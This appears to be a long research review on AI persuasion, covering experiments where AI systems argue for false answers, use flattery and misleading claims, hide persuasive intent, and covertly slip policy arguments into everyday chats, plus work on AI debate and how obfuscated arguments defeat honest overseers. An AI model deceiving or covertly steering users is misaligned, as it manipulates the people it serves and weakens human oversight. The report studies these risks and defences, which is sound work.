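The evidence that AI can persuade people of falsehoods is strongest when people are unsure to begin with. Many of the quiz questions were about things people only half remembered, and everyone in the conspiracy experiments was undecided. To judge whether AI could persuade people of almost any falsehood, we need to know how its persuasiveness changes as a claim becomes easier to recognise as false.

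People are harder to mislead about well-known facts, but not by as much as we might expect. The quiz included some very easy questions, such as whether the first person on the Moon was Neil Armstrong or "Lassie Armstrong". On 12 of the 54 questions, more than 90% of people working alone answered correctly. When Liu and colleagues left these out, the share of people who followed Claude to a wrong answer rose from 45.7% to 50.2%. If each question counted about equally, roughly 30% of people must have followed Claude to the wrong answer on the 12 easy ones. However, these people had little at stake beyond a small payment, and might have been more stubborn about a fact that mattered to them.

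Confidence does not guarantee resistance either. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, an AI argued against the correct answer that each student was most confident in. Their confidence averaged 95%, but 42% of those who had a conversation with the AI switched to the wrong answer. The questions were puzzles about subjects such as physics and probability, chosen because many people get them wrong. One asked whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were the same size. Being 95% sure of the answer to such a puzzle is different from being 95% sure of a familiar fact, such as your own address.

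In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, where people started about 90% confident, human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. GPT-5's rates were 78% and 63%, a smaller difference that could be due to chance. When people began with little confidence, the researchers found no reliable advantage for true answers. These results suggest that the truth helps persuaders most when people hold a firm view, and that it may help less when the persuader is an AI, which can make a coherent case for a false answer more easily than most people can.

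McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment in which 477 people put a health question to a chatbot that gave them false information, including the implausible claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found such information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. But people can find a claim more credible and still not believe it, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone changed an existing belief about cancer treatment.

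There is less evidence on whether AI can persuade people of falsehoods they firmly reject. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, even the firmest believers in election fraud shifted their views, but the AI was arguing for the truth. The opposite test would have an AI try to convince people who are sure the election was fair that it was stolen. Costello and colleagues say that future studies should test whether AI can sow doubt among sceptics.

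People should be hardest to persuade of falsehoods they can see are wrong, such as a claim that it is raining when they are looking at a clear sky. The closest evidence is Anthropic's 2024 test, in which single messages disputing plain facts had little effect. But most of the readers were probably relying on what they had learned rather than what they could see. None of these experiments had a leading model spend a whole conversation trying to persuade people to disbelieve something they could see.

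## What helps people resist an AI that argues for a falsehood?

In four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people who used the same AI assistant repeatedly learned whether they could trust it, but only when someone told them the right answers. Without that feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times.

### Learning from an assistant's mistakes

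In the first three experiments, students answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, GPT-4.5 established a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded how often students switched to its answer.

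In the first experiment, students learned the right answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, which they had felt unsure about, the assistant persuaded 95% of them if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, students received no feedback, and the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

The third experiment was a harder test, because the assistant argued against the correct answer each student was most confident in. The researchers also assigned feedback at random and left out the half-right assistant. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

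| Assistant's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The 10-point difference in the right-hand column could easily be due to chance. The left-hand column shows that feedback can also make people more vulnerable. Feedback protected students from the assistant that was always wrong, but when the assistant had earned their trust, two-thirds of them accepted its first wrong answer. Someone who wanted to mislead people could therefore start by giving them good advice that they can check.

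People trusted the assistant from the start. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and adults recruited online, the AI won 83% of the disagreements on the first question, compared with 50% for human advisers. Bad results lowered people's trust, but good results could raise it only a little because it was already high.

Recognising that an assistant is unreliable may not be enough to make people reject its advice either. Students in the first experiment rated the assistant that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them still took its advice on the last question. They also couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or misleading them on purpose, and rated the two about equally likely.

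Outside experiments, feedback is often slow or missing. A person who follows bad advice about a pension may not find out for decades, and may then blame the markets. On many historical and political questions, no one ever confirms the right answer.

### Knowing the answer already

Jones and colleagues combined the four experiments to find out when true answers were easier to argue for than false ones. Among people who were 50% confident in their first answer, the AI succeeded about equally often with true and false answers. Among people who were 90% confident, it succeeded about 17 percentage points more often with true answers.

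Nearly all of this difference came from people who were right to begin with. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the AI's estimated success rate fell from 82% to 60%. Among people who were wrong to begin with, it fell only from 83% to 77%. Confidence seems to have helped mainly when people had good reasons for it, which they could use to answer the AI.

Few people were in that position, however. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. Confidence may be a better guide to accuracy on subjects more familiar than these puzzles, but people often ask an AI about something because they don't know the answer.

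True answers were also no more persuasive than false ones when the assistant named an answer without explaining it. These one-line hints were much less persuasive than conversations, changing 17% of students' minds on the last question compared with 42%. A conversation therefore makes a false answer more persuasive overall, but it also gives a knowledgeable person an explanation to find fault with.

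People who enjoy thinking hard about problems, a trait called need for cognition, were somewhat more resistant. The AI's success rate was about 4 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation in people's scores on a questionnaire about this trait. People who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability gave more accurate first answers, but were no harder to persuade afterwards.

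Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. With other tactics held constant, the AI's odds of success were 1.8 times as high in conversations where it flattered the person. If the AI succeeded 60% of the time without flattery, that would correspond to about 73% with it. Misleading statements were also associated with success. However, the researchers did not assign tactics at random, and an AI may flatter people who already seem ready to agree. Flattery in the AI's first message still predicted success after they adjusted for what the person had written, but only an experiment that varied flattery could show that it caused the success.

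The AI abandoned its position in 8% of the conversations in which it was arguing for a wrong answer. Almost half of all the conversations in which it gave up were about a single puzzle. A sourdough starter that doubles in size every day is half its day-10 size on day 9, but the AI had to argue for day 5. It gave up in 54% of the conversations in which it had to defend that answer.

Newer models may be less likely to give up. GPT-5 never did in 702 conversations, but by then the researchers had removed the two puzzles on which models gave up most often.

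### Do people notice false claims?

In the British contests over policy issues, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Participants' answers correlated at only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, so inaccuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in their suspicions.

Inaccurate claims were also as closely associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot, and about equally associated with persuasion. This is less surprising given how little time people had. An AI that makes 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation leaves about 23 seconds for each, including the time it takes to read and reply. If people can't spot false claims during the conversation, they need some other reason to be suspicious.

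### Warnings

A short warning before the conversation can help people resist AI persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

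In one study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as whether the country would have fewer problems if it put more emphasis on traditional family ties. Some people in the second study also received a specific warning about which side the AI would argue for.

Warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% across both studies (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). The general warning reduced it by 1.8 points on a 0–100 scale in the first study and by 3.2 points in the second. The specific warning reduced it by 3.5 points, so telling people which side the AI was on added little or nothing.

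The 48% figure is approximate, partly because neither study had a group that talked about something unrelated. The AI usually argued against people's first answers, and some of those answers would have drifted back towards the middle anyway. A warning probably doesn't affect that drift, so the warning may have prevented more than half of the actual persuasion.

Seeing a warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally. But people read the warning just before the conversation, and a notice that appears every day might soon lose its effect. The studies also used political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so they don't show whether a warning protects people from false factual claims.

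Longer training can help too. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played the part of a language model being trained, and an AI was then less able to persuade them. The exercise improved their understanding of AI, but neither that understanding nor their trust in AI predicted who was persuaded, so it is unclear why it worked.

### When suspicion blocks the truth

Suspicion can also stop people from accepting accurate information. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT was instructed to stay truthful while trying to change their minds.

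Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favoured by the opposing party. A stronger version added information about Sam Altman's possible political ties and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Without any message, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder message and 0.86 after the stronger one, so the messages reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%.

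People who saw the stronger message wrote more and argued back more, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. Arguing back would be useful against an AI that was lying, but here it helped people keep a mistaken belief. Anyone who wants people to keep believing a falsehood could therefore tell them that the chatbots correcting it are on the other side.

Both partisan messages reduced persuasion more than a message about a general bias that AI companies try to correct. The effect did not differ reliably between Republicans and Democrats, or between people who said they knew more about the topic and those who said they knew less.

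### Labels

Labelling a message as AI-generated seems to help people resist it much less than warning them about its purpose does. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages moved readers' views by 9.7 percentage points on average. About 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but labels had no significant effect on how far views moved, how accurate the messages seemed or whether people intended to share them.

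Earlier results were mixed on whether knowing that an argument comes from an AI helps people resist it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. But people can rate an argument as less persuasive and still be influenced by it. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, 94% of the people who had talked with GPT-5 correctly guessed that it was an AI, but it was still much more persuasive than the human advisers.

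Warnings worked better than labels, perhaps because they alerted readers that the writer might be trying to sway them, while a label only identifies the writer. However, these studies did not compare warnings and labels directly.

### Would an opposing AI restore the balance?

We could give people a second AI that argues for the other side, instead of making them more suspicious. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both systems to win.

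The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the paper's example, two AIs debate where the judge should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know about the passport delay or the express service in advance, because each AI has a reason to point out what the other left out.

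A short debate could settle a question that the judge could never work through alone. Suppose an AI states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and how many of them are in each half of that range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent says which. The first AI then splits that half in two, and so on. After about 30 rounds, the dispute is about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

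Irving and colleagues expressed this in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge limited to quick calculations can check answers to problems in a class called NP. The same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE by judging a debate between perfect players. PSPACE contains NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger. The honest side wins if it has an opening statement that lets it answer any objection, then any objection to that answer, and so on until the debate ends.

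### Flaws that nobody can find

The argument for debate assumes that the honest AI can always find the lie. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater can prevent this by making an obfuscated argument, where the opponent can only guess which step is false.

For example, suppose one AI uses a standard test to show that a very large number is not prime. The other claims it is prime because it has no factor below some value and none between that value and its square root. At least one of these two claims about factors must be false, but finding out which could require a search too long for either AI. The honest AI can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest AI can say the same about the honest one's proof.

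The judge can't reliably find a false step in a long argument by checking only a few. If one of 100 steps is false, checking five at random finds it only 5% of the time. Rejecting every long argument would not work either, because some true conclusions need long arguments. The UK AI Security Institute has since described a form of debate designed to avoid this problem.

### Experiments with human judges

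*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) recounts that in early experiments, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on questions about a text. Two later experiments, with longer debates between AI systems, had better results.

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They then either questioned two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides or talked with one copy that argued for a randomly chosen side. The table shows how often they were correct. Its last two rows combine results that the researchers reported separately for participants who initially agreed with the AI and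 those who initially disagreed.

| Who the judge heard | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Two opposing AIs | 63% | 70% |
| One AI arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| One AI arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |

Debate prevented most of the damage that a lone dishonest adviser did, but judges did worse with debate than with a lone honest adviser. Adding an opponent therefore helps when we don't know whether an adviser is honest, but makes judges do worse when the adviser is nearly always honest.

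Debate especially helped people who were right but unsure. Among judges who began with a correct answer but low confidence, 12% abandoned it after a debate, compared with 41% after hearing a single adviser.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and had judges choose between a true and a false statement on ten little-known scientific topics. The judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate. A single adviser, who was right half the time, made no significant difference (51% before and 49% after).

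This is a limited success, because guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers ensured that about half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic, and the debate group also started with lower accuracy than the other group, so it had more room to improve. Combining several judges' answers helped further. When the researchers counted the answers as votes and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other added nothing.

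AI judges gained much less. Without any instructions about what to believe, Claude Sonnet 4 was correct 85% of the time before the debates and 79% afterwards, though the drop could be due to chance. This matters for proposals such as *LLM Wardens* (2026), in which another AI oversees a conversation to protect the user from manipulation, because a weak overseer might be misled by the same arguments as the user.

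### What each protection requires

These protections differ in what people need to have before they can use them, and in whether they also weaken arguments for the truth.

| Protection | What it requires | What happens to true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | A trustworthy source of right answers, in time to learn from them | An assistant with a good record becomes more persuasive |
| Knowledge | Good reasons for a belief before the conversation starts | People who are confidently wrong remain fairly easy to correct |
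| Suspicion | A warning, or a reason to distrust the AI | Accurate arguments can lose force too |
| An opposing AI | An honest opponent that can find the flaws | Some of the benefit of an honest adviser is lost |

Suspicion is easier to provide than feedback or knowledge, because it works for someone who is alone with a chatbot and knows nothing about the subject. But it is less effective at helping people tell truth from falsehood. People tend to lack both feedback and knowledge on the questions they most need help with.

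An opposing AI can make up for what people don't know, but only if they consult one. Someone deceived by a chatbot at home hears only one side, and has to become suspicious before they would ask another system to argue the other. A warning might therefore be most useful if it prompted people to get a second opinion instead of just resisting the first, though none of these experiments combined a warning with an opposing AI.

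Developers can also instruct a model to be accurate or correct its false claims afterwards. Both measures worked in the conspiracy experiments, but they depend on whoever controls the AI, so they don't protect people when that person is spreading the falsehood.

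## How long do the changes last, and do they alter behaviour?

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again asked for the opinions of the people who had discussed British policy issues with AI systems and human experts. Most of the change in their views had disappeared. Effects on belief in conspiracy theories have lasted better. AI systems have also persuaded people to sign petitions and give money straight after a conversation.

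### Ten months later

The follow-up took place five to ten months after the conversations, with a median of ten months. The researchers received new ratings from 2,782 people, about 69% of the original participants. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

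The AI was 5.6 points more persuasive than people immediately after the conversations, and still 1.5 points more persuasive later. About 14% of the AI's original effect remained, compared with about 5% of the human persuaders' effect. Those shares are too uncertain to show that AI persuasion lasts longer, but there is no sign that it fades sooner. Opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to be short-lived, so if the AI had won mainly by writing too fast for people to think of objections, we would expect its effect to have faded faster than that of human persuaders.

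### Shorter follow-ups

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) contacted people a month after they had talked with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect remained, or about 4 of the original 10 points. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In an experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, researchers directed people to discuss an assigned issue with a chatbot. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10 standard deviations, which is 2 or 3 points if answers have a standard deviation of 20 to 30 points.

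Belief in conspiracy theories changed more durably. In the first experiment of Costello and colleagues' 2024 study, arguing with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief by 16.8 points more than an unrelated conversation did. Follow-ups after 10 days and two months found no significant further change. The estimated change over two months was 0.03 points (95% confidence interval −2.24 to 2.31), so any fading was probably small. These figures predate the 2026 correction to the data, but Costello and colleagues still report that the effect lasted two months.

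| Subject | Time since the conversation | Share of the AI's effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 2 months | Nearly all |
| British policy issues (2025 study) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Election candidates and a ballot question | More than 1 month | About a third |
| British policy issues (2026 study) | 5–10 months | 14% |

### Why did some changes last longer?

The results of the two British studies differ partly because people had up to ten months to forget in one and only a month in the other. But the effect did not fade at a steady rate. If it had kept losing 60% every month, only about 0.01% would have remained after ten months. The studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of the change fades early and a small part lasts longer.

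Changes in beliefs about conspiracy theories held up better after two months than changes in policy opinions did after one, so the length of the follow-up can't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that factual beliefs are more stable than political attitudes. A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, while support for a policy also depends on what someone values.

Research on ordinary fact-checks suggests that even changes in factual beliefs can fade quickly. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* gives revised results from eight experiments with 17,629 people during the 2020 US election campaign. About 49% of the fact-checks' effect on beliefs remained after a week. After more than two weeks, the estimate was 34%, which could be due to chance, and only one of the six topics studied for that long still showed a clear effect.

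The effect may have lasted because the arguments were tailored. A fact-check gives every reader the same information, whereas GPT-4 Turbo answered the evidence each person had given for their theory. Suppose someone thinks explosives brought down the World Trade Center because burning jet fuel isn't hot enough to melt steel. Once they learn that steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point, they have lost a reason for the belief, and they may not regain it even if they forget who told them. By contrast, someone who came to support a new railway after hearing several facts in its favour may return to their earlier opinion once they forget those facts.

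Costello and colleagues also suggest that people thought carefully about the arguments, which psychologists associate with lasting change. But their study had no group that received general arguments, so it can't show how much the tailoring mattered. The political chatbots, too, relied on facts and replied to what people wrote, yet most of their effect faded. Participants in the political studies may have heard more from the other side afterwards, because parties and newspapers constantly argue about public policy.

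Differences in who returned are a less likely explanation. In the conspiracy study, 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but the estimated effect was still 12.7 points when Costello and colleagues assumed that all of them had gone back to their original belief. In the 2026 study, the people who returned had initially changed their views about as much as participants in general, and the researchers compared their later ratings with their own earlier ones, so the loss is not a result of persuadable people dropping out. People who did not return might have kept a larger or smaller share of the change, but participants who had talked with an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked with a person.

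Two other experiments found changes that lasted two weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people who talked with a model that favoured judging actions by their consequences shifted towards that view, and the shift did not fade significantly. Among people whose model favoured following moral rules, the shift faded partly. Each group had only about 60 people, too few to detect a small decline. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) measured intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one might be wrong, in 400 participants. The effect was almost the same after 14 days as immediately after the conversation.

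A change in belief can last without making people better at judging new claims. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), participants judged true and false information over four weeks, sometimes with an AI's help. They were much more accurate with the AI, but their accuracy on new items without it declined over that period.

The changes in belief that lasted best were towards the truth, and this evidence doesn't show whether false beliefs last as long. When Costello and colleagues had AI systems promote conspiracy theories, the researchers corrected the false claims at the end of the session, so they could not measure how long those beliefs would have lasted.

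### Were participants just being polite?

Politeness is unlikely to explain the effect that remained after ten months, because to please the researchers, participants would have had to remember which side a stranger took in a 14-minute chat and still feel obliged to agree. This argument is weaker for short follow-ups, since after ten days people may remember their last answer and repeat it to seem consistent.

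A change of mind that fades may still have been sincere, because people forget good arguments as well as bad ones. A juror who found a speech convincing may remember little of it a year later.

### Giving money to charity

For their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British company that had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. Participants talked with a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6 for about ten minutes, or had an unrelated conversation with an AI. They then received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. The researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve.

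Claude raised the share of the bonus that people donated by 21.3 percentage points compared with the control group, or about 21 pence per person. The canvassers raised it by 6.6 points. Claude persuaded 6 percentage points more people to give something, and those who gave also donated more, by 12.9 points.

Participants said Claude did more than the canvassers to help them plan when and how to give, and to lead them from small commitments to larger ones. These answers are only weak evidence of how Claude succeeded, because participants rated it higher on all 14 questions about persuasive methods. This may be because people who have just decided to give think well of whoever asked them.

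These donations are much better evidence of persuasion than a number on a scale, because people gave up money they could have kept. But the amount was small and they had only just received it. AppcoUK's earlier campaign raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, an average of about £36 each. The experiment doesn't show that an AI would be three times as good as a canvasser at getting people to give £36 of their own money, or to set up a monthly payment.

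About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this decision. Claude's estimated lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7 points to 1.4 (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 5.0). The charity still had the first donation, so a short-lived effect can be enough for a fundraiser who wants a single gift, but getting people to keep choosing to give would require persuading them again.

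### Signing petitions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI systems tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. The researchers instructed the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. They counted participants as having signed only if they opened a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

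A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also gave the organisation 8 pence more of a bonus worth between 50 pence and £4. They clicked slightly more often in a tedious task that earned it money, but that result depended on a single petition about child poverty. The effects on signing were similar to, and often larger than, those in earlier studies of persuasion, including face-to-face canvassing, though the comparison is rough because those studies varied so much in their methods and causes.

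### Changing minds and prompting action

The versions of the AI that most increased support for the petition did not reliably produce the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies, and neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

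These correlations compare versions of the AI rather than individual people, so a person who comes to support a petition may still be more likely to sign it. They are also very uncertain. With only eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies had similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, which left little variation to explain.

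Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, as in the earlier political experiments, but the least effective way to get them to sign. Asking people to plan when, where and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points. Letting the AI choose among all the strategies worked best, raising signing by 23.7 points. People who said they had learned more were no more likely to sign. When the researchers averaged the answers for each version of the AI, learning correlated strongly with changes in support (0.87 and 0.85) but not with signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

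Part of the explanation may be that opinions and actions changed among different people. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who already did. Someone who has always wanted to protect old trees already knows most of the reasons to, but may never have done anything about it. A conversation can get that person to act without changing their opinion. In the conspiracy experiments too, debunking sometimes changed what people would post online without changing what they privately believed.

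The AI's lead over the debaters in changing opinions might therefore not carry over to actions. The donation experiment suggests that AI can have an advantage in changing actions too, although it used different instructions and tested only one charity.

### Lasting until a vote or a purchase

For a political campaign, timing could matter as much as persuasive skill. The American chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. If a third of that remained after a month, the effect on election day would be about 1.3 points. A campaign would therefore do better to hold its conversations shortly before people vote, when its opponents are also trying hardest to reach them. It could also talk to the same people repeatedly, but Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether this maintains or adds to the effect.

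Fading effects are less of a problem for mobilising supporters, because supporters already hold the belief and a chatbot can ask them to act immediately. For example, it could help them apply for a postal vote during the conversation. The petition results make this plausible, but signing a petition is easier than voting, and these experiments did not measure whether anyone voted.

A seller or swindler may need to persuade someone for only a few minutes if that person can pay during the chat. A swindler's victim won't get the money back just by having doubts later. The fading of persuasion protects people more when they take weeks to decide, as many do when buying a house, or when they have to keep agreeing, as with a subscription they can cancel.

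## How much do chatbots change beliefs in everyday use?

The field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* tested persuasion in people's ordinary use of a chatbot instead of in paid conversations on a set topic. For eight weeks in 2026, the chatbot slipped arguments about one policy into their conversations. The effect on their views was about a tenth as large as that of a single conversation devoted to persuasion.

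### Eight weeks of hints

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own chatbot, with features such as web search and voice conversations, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. For the first four weeks, participants did paid tasks with an unmodified version, such as planning a trip, so that they would get to know and trust it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group kept the unmodified chatbot for eight more weeks. A second group also kept it, but had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The third group, with 1,422 people, unknowingly received a version that argued against their existing view of universal basic income.

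This version had a hidden addition to its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives from whoever runs it. When a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, money, taxes or automation, the chatbot was instructed to work in one or two sentences for or against a basic income. It could do this only once per conversation, and only if there was a natural opening. For example, someone who asked for help with a budget after losing a job might read that regular payments from the state would make such shocks easier to survive.

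The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it is relevant to many everyday questions. Both features should have made persuasion easier.

The hints shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069), or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation shifted views by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. If the question had been a ballot proposal for payments of $1,500 a month, the hints would have changed the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point figure could easily be due to chance. In seven of the eight weeks, there was no detectable effect in the surveys, and there was no sign that one was building up.

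### Why did the hints do so little?

After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had seen at least one mention. The chatbot would have had fewer chances to bring up most other political subjects, because economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

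Low exposure explains only part of the result. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who encountered at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 for the people who encountered an argument because of the experiment. If low exposure had been the only obstacle, that effect would have been close to 0.36. So limited exposure roughly halved the effect, and the weakness of the message reduced it by a further factor of about five.

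The hints were short. In conversations that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it had a median of 54 words, while the chatbot wrote 212 words in the open conversation. The hints were also asides in conversations about something else, so people had little reason to think about them or reply. Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey. Among people whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening to raise the topic in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of seeing an argument was 0.14 standard deviations, twice the overall figure. But these people used the chatbot differently from the others, so the comparison is only suggestive.

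People's views changed by similar amounts whether they had more or fewer persuasive conversations with the chatbot. The researchers used conversations from the first four weeks to predict who would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations in eight weeks, and the bottom third 0.78. Both averages are low, so we can't infer what would happen to someone who met the same argument every day.

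The models were capable of persuasion. In a separate test, one conversation about basic income shifted views by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other. When the researchers paid people to discuss social media, a similar hidden instruction to present it favourably shifted their views by 0.17.

### Would users notice?

Participants in the stealth group were slightly more likely than the control group to think that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were only about 0.12 to 0.14 points on five-point scales. The stealth group trusted the chatbot as much as the control group did and sent it about as many messages, so the commercial cost of the hints is less certain than their answers suggest.

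A company could get a larger effect by raising the subject more often or arguing for longer, but more users might then notice. Velez and colleagues also point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's replies. Outsiders could therefore detect it by regularly asking the same questions and checking whether the answers change.

The experiment covers one issue and one deliberately restrained instruction. The researchers did not post-train the models to be more persuasive, which had large effects in some of the British experiments. They also did not test other ways of slanting a chatbot, such as having it search biased sources. Four weeks is a short time to build trust, and some people may use one assistant for years. On the other hand, participants earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, which probably gave the chatbot more chances to influence them than ordinary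 use would, and views on a more familiar or partisan issue should be harder to change. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the effect in the first was so small, so we don't know how long that effect lasted.

### How often do people discuss politics with a chatbot?

Users can raise political subjects themselves, giving a chatbot a chance to influence them without covertly introducing the topic. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. In about 0.01%, users asked Claude whom or what to vote for.

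These figures are shares of conversations, so the share of people who discuss an election at some point could be much higher. At a rate of 0.51%, someone who has 20 conversations a week would have about one on elections or voting every ten weeks.

The rate also rises around elections. On Election Day in November, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). That is about ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. In less prominent contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask for help deciding. Many voters have no settled view on these contests, such as the Massachusetts measure on psychedelic drugs, where a chatbot had an unusually large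 effect.

Some of these conversations end in a recommendation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal voter in Los Angeles who wanted to keep a Republican out of the top two in the mayoral primary. She asked Claude for strategic options, and it advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of another candidate, Nithya Raman. She had asked for the advice and told Claude her aim, so the case is not evidence that Claude was steering her. But a chatbot asked for voting advice would have a far better opportunity to persuade than one that mentions a policy in passing.

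### Multiplying reach by effect

The average effect of a persuasion campaign on a whole population is the product of three numbers: the share of people it reaches, its effect on those people, and the share of that effect that lasts until it matters. If any of these is close to zero, the average effect will be too. The table illustrates the arithmetic for an imaginary election with 5 million voters, and all of its figures are invented.

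| Imaginary case | Voters reached | Share of them won over | Share of those who stay won over until the vote | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign advertises its chatbot a month before the vote | 1% | 10% | One third | About 1,700 |
| The same campaign waits until the last day | 1% | 10% | All | 5,000 |
| A popular chatbot quietly favours one side | 25% | 1% | All | 12,500 |
| Undecided voters ask a biased chatbot for advice on the last day | 5% | 20% | All | 50,000 |

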